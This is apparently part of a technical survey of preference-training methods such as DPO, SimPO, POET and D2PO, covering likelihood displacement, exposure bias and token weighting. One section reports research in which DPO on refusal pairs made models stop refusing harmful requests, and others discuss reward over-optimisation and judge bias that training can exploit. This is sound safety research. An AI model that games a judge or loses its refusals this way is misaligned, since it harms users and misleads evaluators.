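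All of these rewards increase with the average log-likelihood, so they rank any two answers in the same order as it does and have no mismatch with it. They differ in the size of their gradient with respect to each answer's average log-likelihood. In the example pair, p is 0.235 for the preferred answer and 0.120 for the rejected one. SimPO's gradient is the same size for both answers. SimPER's gradient is proportional to p, so it is about twice as large for the preferred answer. With α = 1, AlphaPO's gradient is about twice as large for the rejected answer.

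Any difference in quality between these methods must therefore come from something other than the match. One plausible cause is the shape of the reward, which affects whether training widens the gap between the two answers by making the preferred one more likely or the rejected one less likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried AlphaPO's reward and again found that pairwise losses worked better than pointwise ones.

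### Settings, seeds and a single judge

Several of the gaps above are smaller than the effect of changing one setting. In the Tülu 3 comparison, cutting length-normalised DPO from three passes over the data to one raised its score by 3.9 points, with the other settings in the table unchanged. The best setting can depend on the data. For the 70B model, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 1.6 points higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ with one mix of preference data and 3.2 points lower with another.

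Settings don't carry over between methods either. The SamPO paper used β = 0.1 for the DPO variants it compared, but SimPO's performance collapsed at that value when training ran for three epochs, so the paper trained SimPO with β = 2.5 for one epoch. Giving both methods the same settings therefore handicaps one of them, while tuning them separately favors whichever gets the larger hyperparameter search.

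Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane ran DPO four times with different seeds, and after 1,000 steps the margins ranged from 152 to 2,219. Many published comparisons use only one run per method. The error bars that usually accompany a win rate reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs.

Relying on a single judge is a separate problem that extra seeds do not fix. SimPO's clearest wins come from AlpacaEval 2, where one version of GPT-4 judges every comparison. If that model favors the layout or tone of SimPO's answers, the bias will appear in every replication. Length control removes one known bias, and a later section covers how training can exploit others.

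### An experiment that would isolate the match

HyPO comes closest so far to answering this question, because it differs from DPO only on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks. However, HyPO ignores the reference model on those pairs, which replaces a negative margin with zero and so also raises the average margin. A control run that added the same average amount to every pair's margin would show how much of the improvement remained.

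A cleaner design would start from length-normalised DPO and change only the margins. One run would use the reference model's margin for each pair. A second would give every pair the mean of those margins, which would remove the mismatch while keeping length normalisation, β and the average margin fixed. A third would shuffle the reference model's margins among the pairs. If shuffled margins did as much harm as the real ones, the cause would be uneven margins in general, not the reference model's mistakes. Each version would need the same tuning budget, several seeds, more than one judge, and some tasks with checkable answers.

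Experiments should also vary the decoder. The theory behind SimPO is that training should match how text is generated, so it predicts that the best training score depends on the decoding procedure. A model trained on summed log-likelihood should gain most under plain sampling, and one trained on average log-likelihood should gain most under beam search with length normalisation. If the average beat the sum by the same amount under both decoders, its advantage would have to come from something other than matching the decoder, most likely its better handling of length during training.

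## Does making preferred answers more likely make a model's own answers better?

Making preferred answers more likely improves a model's own answers only up to a point. Preference training often makes the preferred answers in its data less likely, but the resulting models usually write better answers than before. When researchers forced the preferred answers to stay likely, chat quality fell in most of their experiments.

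### A lower loss and a less likely answer

DPO's loss can fall while both the preferred and rejected answers lose probability, as an earlier example showed. To see where that probability might go, suppose a prompt has just three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference model | After training | Another outcome with the same loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
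| Neither | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

With β = 1, the implicit rewards after training are log(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 for the preferred answer and log(0.02/0.40) = −3.00 for the rejected one. The margin is 2.30, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.10. But the preferred answer is half as likely as before, and 78% of the time the model gives an answer that was not in any comparison. The last column would be a much safer result, but its loss is the same because the preferred answer is again ten times as likely as the rejected one.

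Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for this fall in the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In the example, suppose the preferred answer is worth 1 point and the rejected one 0. If the third answer is also worth 1, the average score of the model's output rises from 0.60 to 0.98. If the third answer is worth −1, the average falls from 0.20 to −0.58.

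It is sometimes desirable for a preferred answer to become less likely. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that a model should imitate both answers when both are good and forget both when both are poor, but a preference alone doesn't show which case applies. Their methods also use the gap between the two answers' ratings, which shows how much better the preferred answer is, although two good answers can have the same gap as two poor ones.

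### Pairs that are too alike

According to Razin and colleagues, an early explanation by Arka Pal and colleagues in 2024 linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes turn one answer into the other. If two solutions to a sum differ by one digit, the push against the rejected solution acts on almost the same text as the push towards the preferred one.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen even with short answers and few examples. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word reply, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred reply's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts. Other spellings of the preferred word also gained probability in every row.

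| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words with another meaning that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None of note |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |

Training a model to choose "No" over "Never" can make it produce "Yes" because of how the model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

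In a simplified example, each word's vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The direction of movement is the number for "No" minus the number for "Never", or 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Multiplying each word's number by −0.5 gives the change in its score, so "No" falls by 0.5, "Never" falls by 0.75 and "Yes" rises by 0.5. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most. This example ignores changes to the words' own vectors.

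For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal vectors just before each token of the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

and a higher score predicts more displacement. To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The order of the groups matched the amount of displacement exactly, and in low-scoring groups the preferred answers became more likely. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer that was longer than the preferred one, so length matters here too.

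For the same pairs, edit distance did not predict displacement. However, UltraFeedback's answers come from many different models and are probably rarely near-copies, so this result is weak evidence about datasets where two answers differ by a digit.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

The most worrying result came from an attempt to make models safer. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a small reward model to choose the preferred answer.

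During DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Refusals fell even though nothing in the data rewarded compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair makes one refusal less likely to separate it from the other, much as in the "No" and "Never" experiment.

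Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept much more than 15% of the pairs. The researchers note that DPO has generally improved instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat training.

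### The probability goes to what was already likely

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers another explanation, called the *squeezing effect*. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability also raises the raw scores of all other tokens, each in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows a step of size 1 that lowers token D's log-probability.

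| Token | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, so nearly all of A's 0.08 gain came from B and C. If B belongs to the preferred answer, pushing D down has made that answer less likely. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, but this push may be too weak to offset the loss. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable, which is common when other models or people wrote the pairs.

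Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models and tracked the log-likelihood of many kinds of answers, including rephrasings and replies to other questions. During DPO, the log-likelihood of almost all these answers fell. But the summed log-probability of the model's top token at each position of the preferred answer rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The models were putting more probability on the tokens they already rated most likely. Those tokens do not necessarily make good text, and this shift may explain why some models start repeating phrases. Most recipes use fewer than eight passes, so the effect should be milder in typical training.

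To fix this, they fine-tuned on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the model's answers to those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the account to models that also read images, and again traces squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy to reject. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* links squeezing to updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and addresses it by changing the optimiser instead of the data.

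The two explanations have conflicting implications for the choice of data. Ren and Sutherland's analysis supports training on pairs that the model wrote itself, because those answers are not improbable under the model. But two answers from one model are more likely to resemble each other, and the models in the refusal experiment had written their own pairs. Such data probably needs a check that the two answers differ in the behaviour that training is meant to change.

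### SimPO has the same problem

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) reports displacement with both DPO and SimPO. SimPO doesn't use a reference model, so the reference model can't be the only cause.

When Im and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But the log-probability of the token that lost most in each answer typically fell by about 10, which by itself makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. A large fall in an answer's likelihood may therefore reflect one or two words the model has stopped using, while the rest is about as likely as before. Im and colleagues give this as the reason models improve despite displacement.

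### What it costs to keep preferred answers likely

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive (DPOP), subtracts a penalty from DPO's reward margin whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

λ × max(0, log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x)])

In the three-answer example with λ = 5, the penalty is 5 × log 2 = 3.47. The loss then rises from 0.69 to 1.44 instead of falling to 0.10, so training would steer away from that outcome. CPO instead adds an ordinary fine-tuning term, −λ log π(y_w | x), which pushes the preferred answer's probability up even when it has not fallen.

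Chen, Liu and colleagues at Amazon compared these methods in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024). Each model generated its own answers, and either the reward model ArmoRM or a Llama 3.1 model selected the preferred ones. Their version of CPO adds the fine-tuning term, averaged over tokens, to SimPO, so comparing the two shows roughly what that term does. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by Mixtral 8x7B.

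| Model and labeller | Start | DPO | DPOP | SimPO | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 47.6 | 58.1 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 8B | 47.6 | 72.9 | 54.7 | 66.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 70B | 47.6 | 73.1 | 54.2 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Mistral 7B, ArmoRM | 25.0 | 38.1 | 28.7 | 49.9 | 28.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 8B | 25.0 | 60.3 | 42.0 | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 70B | 25.0 | 67.8 | 41.3 | 61.1 | 48.6 |

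DPOP scored below DPO in all six rows, and CPO scored below SimPO in five. In the sixth, CPO scored 16 points above SimPO, so the fine-tuning term isn't always harmful.

The best SimPO model gave the preferred answers an average log-likelihood of about −2.5 per token, or a typical token probability of 0.08. The starting model had written those answers. A model can thus assign quite low probability to its own former best answers and still win far more comparisons than before.

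Chen, Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that penalises a fall in likelihood only when it exceeds a set amount. This hardly changed Llama's results. For Mistral trained with SimPO, it raised the AlpacaEval score from 61.1% to 65.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 70.8% to 63.1%.

Im and colleagues try to hold the pair's combined probability steady instead of protecting the preferred answer. Write p for the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities under the policy, and p_ref for the same quantity under the reference model. Their penalty is

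λ × (log [(p(y_w) + p(y_l)) / (p_ref(y_w) + p_ref(y_l))])²

In the three-answer example, with each answer treated as one token, the pair's total probability falls from 0.80 to 0.22, and the penalty at λ = 1 is 1.67. In the safer outcome in the last column, the total stays at 0.80, so the penalty is zero. Im and colleagues call this normalising the reward, which is a little misleading because a language model's probabilities always add up to one. The penalty only discourages probability from moving in or out of the pair.

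They trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table's first three columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last three give the average change in points on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Method | Mistral 7B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | OLMo 7B, chat | Mistral 7B, tests | Llama 3.1 8B, tests | OLMo 7B, tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 | – | – | – |
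| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| DPO with normalised reward | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3 | 26.7 | 5.2 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| SimPO with normalised reward | 26.1 | 25.5 | 8.7 | −3.4 | +3.7 | −4.8 |

DPOP kept or improved the test scores but did not improve chat performance. The fine-tuning term did badly in chat, perhaps because UltraFeedback's preferred answers come from older models, and copying them does little to improve a newer one. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar terms also mostly hurt performance in the Amazon experiments, where the models had written the answers themselves.

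DPO with the new penalty beat plain DPO in all six columns, but it also divides by length, which plain DPO does not. Removing the penalty made the chat results worse, so length normalisation isn't responsible for the whole gain. The results for SimPO were mixed, and adding the penalty loses the time and memory that SimPO saves by not using a reference model.

### The best models were in the middle

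Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether a higher likelihood for preferred answers goes with better output. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. At regular points in training, they used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other systems, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

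The best models gave the preferred answers a moderate likelihood. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the results better than a straight line, with about a quarter less error for both model sizes. Combining the highest likelihood for preferred answers with the lowest for rejected ones did not produce the best results either. Likelihood was not significantly correlated with output length, so these results do not simply reflect longer answers.

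On two sets of trivia questions, however, models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood scored better. This fits the GSM8K results for SimPO, where adding a fine-tuning term helped arithmetic but hurt chat. Recalling a fact means reproducing a particular string or something close to it, while an open-ended request has many good replies.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gains seen when preferred answers become slightly less likely to more varied output. This explanation is plausible but hard to establish from training curves, because the same updates that lower the likelihood also teach the model which answers people like. Their most direct test added a fine-tuning term to DPO at several strengths. The term had little effect when it barely changed the likelihood, and could reduce quality when it raised it.

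They also identify two warning signs that a model has moved too far. With DPO and IPO, the entropy over the ten most probable tokens first rose, as the model spread its probability more evenly, and then fell as the model concentrated it on tokens outside the preferred answers. Quality often peaked at the turning point. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability fell. Sampling then picks unlikely tokens more often, which can make a model switch languages mid-answer. Both signs take little computation to monitor, so a developer could use them to decide when to stop training.

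### Ranking accuracy and win rate part ways

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison using ranking accuracy. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and, at successive checkpoints, had GPT-4 judge its answers to 500 training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

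The model's answers got worse while its loss on held-out pairs was still going down, so this was not ordinary overfitting. The model was still getting better at scoring new pairs, and a developer who watched only the held-out loss would have trained for too long.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by values from 0 to 2. The two measures moved together when that term was strong. With a weaker term, the model could raise its ranking accuracy more easily, but it also drifted further from the reference model, and the two measures stopped moving together. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margin too much damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. SimPO's experiments with larger margins also suggest this.

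*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Why scoring answers well differs from writing good ones

A long answer from the dataset is something the model will practically never write word for word. If its summed log-likelihood rises from −200 to −150, its probability goes from about 10⁻⁸⁷ to 10⁻⁶⁵, and no user will see it either way. Quality depends on the average over everything the model might write:

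average quality = sum over all answers y of π(y | x) × quality(y)

The recorded pair contributes almost nothing to this sum, so training on it can help only if the changes carry over to other answers. There is some evidence that they do. Ren and Sutherland tracked rephrasings that were not in the training data. Nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, but the rephrasings of preferred answers lost probability more slowly than the rephrasings of rejected ones.

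Making preferred answers more likely does not guarantee that a model's own answers improve. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* attributes part of the decline in quality to training on fixed answers, which leaves the probabilities of other answers under-constrained. DPO can produce a policy that earns less true reward than the one it started from, according to *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

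Ranking two answers is also easier than writing one. As Chen and colleagues note, a model could learn to rank answers accurately by becoming a good classifier, without being able to write good text. For example, it can rank an answer last just by detecting an insult in it, but avoiding insults is only a small part of answering well.

Scoring a recorded answer and writing a new one also use different contexts. The model scores the fiftieth token of a recorded answer after reading the 49 tokens before it in the dataset, but it writes its own fiftieth token after reading 49 tokens that it chose itself. If an early choice leads to a kind of answer that appears in none of the pairs, the training scores are very weak evidence of what the model will write next.

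## Do the first tokens of an answer need more weight in training?

Some evidence suggests that they do, but it is weaker than the headline results imply. Several methods that give the opening of an answer more influence beat DPO, one of them by almost 12 points on AlpacaEval 2. But most of these methods also reduce the effect of unequal answer lengths, which seems to explain much of the gain.

### Exposure bias

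*Exposure bias* is the difference in context described above, between scoring recorded text and continuing the model's own text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) analyses it by treating an answer as a sequence of choices. At each step, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The model chooses the next token, which becomes part of the next state. It cannot take a token back, so an early mistake stays in the context of everything that follows.

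Suppose a model makes errors at an average rate of ε per token when it continues recorded text. Over T tokens of its own text, the expected number of errors is between Tε, if mistakes don't affect later tokens, and T²ε, in the worst case. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is between 0.1 and 10 errors.

Arora and colleagues had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens and measured its errors against a fine-tuned GPT-2. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than it would have if errors did not accumulate, and plain sampling produced 39% more. Both totals were far below the worst case, which would be hundreds of times larger.

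Errors also accumulate in newer models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that this happened quickly when Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on a larger model's text, had to continue its own. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) likewise argues that tiny errors add up, so the deviation grows with length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes that errors compound evenly across tokens, because majority voting would then mostly collect more failures, yet it improves accuracy. The paper also cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

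Exposure bias is a reason to care about how answers begin, but putting more weight on the openings of recorded answers does not remove it, because the model still never trains on its own text. At best, the extra weight makes bad openings less frequent. Training on the model's own answers, which the next section covers, is a more direct remedy.

### How late tokens can satisfy the reward

DPO's implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, so the loss depends on the total margin and not on which tokens produce it. For example, suppose two answers have 100 tokens each, and training leaves the probabilities of the first 20 tokens of both unchanged. It then raises the log-probability of each later preferred token by 0.05 and lowers that of each later rejected token by 0.05. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 80 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But the model is still as likely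 as before to begin with the rejected opening, and if it does, the gains on the preferred answer's later tokens may not help.

Xiao and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) use the term *reward-generation gap* for the mismatch between the training objectives of direct alignment algorithms and the way models generate text token by token. They identify the treatment of an answer's first tokens as one contributor. On UltraFeedback prompts, models were much less certain about early tokens than about later ones, yet the reward weights every token equally, so hundreds of later tokens can outweigh the first few.

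Quality differences tend to appear early in an answer. Xiao and colleagues cut the answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had a model complete each fragment several times, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of the preferred answers scored higher even when the fragment was only a few tokens long, and the gap grew at a slowing rate as the fragments got longer.

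Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on whole and shortened answers. The length-controlled win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on whole answers, 25.2% with the first half of each answer and 21.1% with the first quarter. Training on the first half therefore worked about as well as training on whole answers, although whole answers raised the win rate by only 3.4 points.

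Qi and colleagues found that a DPO-trained model differed from its reference model mostly in the early tokens. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same in three model families and concluded that training should emphasise early tokens. But these models were trained with equal weight on every token, so the findings don't show that early tokens need more. One could also conclude that DPO already makes most of its changes where they matter.

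### Cutting both answers to the same length

Xiao and colleagues' method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), shortens the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then trains as usual. If the preferred answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 25, training uses the first 25 of each. POET needs no new settings and works with any direct alignment algorithm. Early tokens gain influence only because POET always cuts text from the end. It does not weight them more heavily within a pair, and it changes nothing when the two answers are equally long.

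Xiao and colleagues support the method with a theorem about comparing two unfinished answers. Each answer's score is the reward it has earned so far plus the value of its position, which is the best result one could expect from there on. They prove that the ideal policy for these comparisons is the same as DPO's ideal policy for whole answers. In the proof, the reward earned so far equals the value at the prompt, plus the sum of DPO's token terms, minus the value at the cutoff. The score adds back the value at the cutoff, which cancels the last term. The value at the prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels when they are compared, leaving DPO's usual formula applied to the unfinished answers.

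In practice nobody has labels for unfinished answers or knows the value of a position, so POET reuses the label of the whole pair. The proof also works with 10 tokens of one answer and 50 of the other, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer equal lengths. Since the ideal policy stays the same, any improvement has to come from how training behaves with limited data.

To check the labels, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete each shortened answer and tested whether the two answers in each pair still ranked the same way. They did in 91.4% of the original UltraFeedback pairs, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of the pairs in two sets that Llama 3 8B Instruct had written. The 98.5% figure may be too high, because the reward model that checked those pairs had also labelled them.

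### Large gains on base models, mixed ones elsewhere

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and plain win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent. Both use DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so the scores aren't comparable with those from papers that used GPT-4 Turbo.

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2 | With POET | Arena-Hard | With POET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base, DPO | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
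| Llama-3-Base, DPO | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, DPO | 65.9 | 70.4 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct, DPO | 78.4 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 20.0 | 24.2 | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3-Base, SimPO | 28.0 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 14.8 |

POET nearly doubled DPO's score on Mistral-Base, but the gains on instruction-tuned models were small or mixed. On Llama-3-Instruct, adding POET to DPO lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.2 points. It also made AlpacaEval answers about a fifth shorter, so part of the drop may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

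With SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, POET lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.8 points on preference pairs labelled by a weak reward model, and raised it by 2.0 on pairs labelled by a stronger one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to pairs that are too close in quality, whose order the cut can more easily reverse. That can't be the main factor overall, because the original UltraFeedback pairs had the lowest consistency (91.4%) and POET produced its largest gains on them.

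After DPO on pairs in which the safer answer was preferred, Mistral-Base gave safe replies to 45.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a safety test. Using POET instead raised this to 82.1%, and raised Llama-3-Base's rate from 78.3% to 87.3%. One would expect openings to matter most for safety, since the first few words usually show whether a reply is a refusal. However, every request in AdvBench is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

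### Is it the opening or the equal length?

An ablation on Mistral-Base helps to separate the two. Xiao and colleagues either kept a fixed share of each answer, which leaves the lengths unequal, or made the lengths equal first and then kept that share. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, unequal lengths | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
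| DPO, equal lengths | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO, unequal lengths | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO, equal lengths | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

For DPO, dropping the second half of every answer added 4.3 points, while equalising the lengths added 11.8. Once the lengths were equal, dropping the second half added only 0.2 points, which suggests that the earlier gain did not come from concentrating on the opening.

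SamPO is a better control because it uses a random subset of tokens, equally many from each answer, without favouring the opening. It scored 22.4% with DPO on this model, so equal token counts alone produced about four fifths of POET's gain. The remaining 2.3 points could come from favouring the opening or from random variation between runs.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* shows how much unequal answer lengths can harm DPO training. When Tülu 2 13B was trained with DPO only on pairs whose preferred answer was shorter, its average over five benchmarks fell from 49.7 to 40.6, and it followed just 6% of the instructions in IFEval. When it was trained with SamPO on the same pairs, the average stayed at 49.7.

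SimPO seems to be a counterexample. SamPO did not improve its score, but POET raised it from 20.0% to 24.2%. The opening tokens could explain this gain, but so could a length bias that SimPO's averaging leaves and that POET removes but SamPO doesn't. Suppose the first 50 tokens of any answer have an average log-probability of −2 and later tokens −1. A 50-token answer then averages −2 and a 200-token answer −1.25, even if neither is better. SamPO's random sample of the long answer still averages about −1.25, whereas the first 50 tokens, which POET keeps, average −2. Keeping the first half of each answer also leaves a gap (−2 against −1.5), which is consistent with SimPO's poor results when lengths are unequal.

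A cleaner test would cut both answers to equal length in different places, keeping the opening in one run and the ending in another.

### Weights that fade with position

Shao and colleagues' method, D2PO, weights the token at position t by γ^t in DPO's sum. At their preferred setting, γ = 0.98, a token at position 100 has 13% of the first token's weight, and one at position 200 has under 2%. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on pairs of their own answers.

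| Model | Start | DPO | SamPO | D2PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.1 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.2 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 59.7 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 62.1 |

Human evaluators, like the judge, preferred D2PO to DPO. The four evaluators compared 200 pairs of Gemma answers from each benchmark, and D2PO won 67% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard, counting ties as half.

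Xiao and colleagues found the opposite order on Mistral-Base, where D2PO reached 15.1% and SamPO 22.4%. The data may explain the reversal, because UltraFeedback's original pairs, which they used, have a strong length bias, whereas self-written pairs have little for SamPO to correct. D2PO's lead on self-written pairs is therefore the best evidence that the first tokens need more weight.

Even this evidence has a confounder, because D2PO's fading weights shrink the whole reward. A 400-token answer counts as about 50 tokens, which reduces the reward's scale about as much as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.0125. Shao and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for DPO and its variants, although Xiao and colleagues, following Meng and colleagues, used 0.01 for DPO. Some of D2PO's lead may therefore come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model. Running DPO with smaller values of β would show how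 much.

Shao and colleagues also report that values of γ above 1, which give later tokens more weight, did worse than DPO. But these values also make the length of an answer matter more. At γ = 1.01, the 400th token would count more than 50 times as much as the first.

### Weights that depend on the words

The important tokens may also be anywhere in the answer. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates each token's importance with two extra models, one trained with ordinary DPO and the other with the labels swapped. If the first model assigns a token a much higher probability than the second does, the token gets a high weight in a preferred answer and a low weight in a rejected one.

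On a safety dataset, this raised the share of safe replies from Llama 2 7B from 74.4% under DPO to 96.7%. Setting all weights to one gave 74.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from the weights. The highest weights fell on safety-related words in preferred answers and on words promoting harm in rejected ones, although the method has no rule about position. The drawback is that it requires training two more models. A version that instead prompts one model to be harmless or harmful did little better than DPO.

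The 2026 follow-ups also base token weights on more than position. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) derives them from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on other tokens, and criticises D2PO's rule as rigid. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training overlapped little with those late in training, so it updates the weights as training proceeds. *GAW-PO* (2026) changes weights only in the rejected answer, reducing them for tokens whose penalty would interfere with preferred behaviour.

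### When the ending decides

Giving early tokens more weight should do harm when the reason for a preference comes late. Suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem agree until the last line, where only the preferred one is right. If the preferred solution has 240 tokens and the rejected one has 200, POET cuts off the correct result and keeps the wrong one. D2PO keeps both results but gives them less than 2% of the first token's weight. The same problem arises with a program that has a bug in its last function, or a helpful reply that ends with dangerous advice.

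Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that direct alignment algorithms are rarely used for such tasks. In their experiments, POET raised GSM8K scores in six of eight comparisons and lowered them by 2 to 2.5 points in the other two. But those models had trained on general chat data, so the results provide little evidence about training on pairs of mathematical solutions.

Qi and colleagues worry more broadly that training on shortened answers may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value. In safety training, a model that mainly learns to open with a refusal may learn little about how to continue if its reply begins some other way.

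## Does reinforcement learning on the model's own answers remove the mismatch?

Reinforcement learning removes the ranking mismatch from training because it scores answers the model has just generated, rather than comparing the likelihoods of recorded ones. It often produces better models than training on a fixed set of pairs, although the separate reward model may account for much of the improvement. Typical implementations also introduce new mismatches, the most harmful of which is a numerical one between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them.

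### Following the reward directly

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, try to raise the average reward of whatever the model writes. This is the earlier formula for average quality with a reward R in place of quality, so its gradient is the sum of R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) over all answers. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the sum is again an average over the model's own answers, and samples are enough to estimate it:

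gradient = average over answers y sampled from π of (R(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

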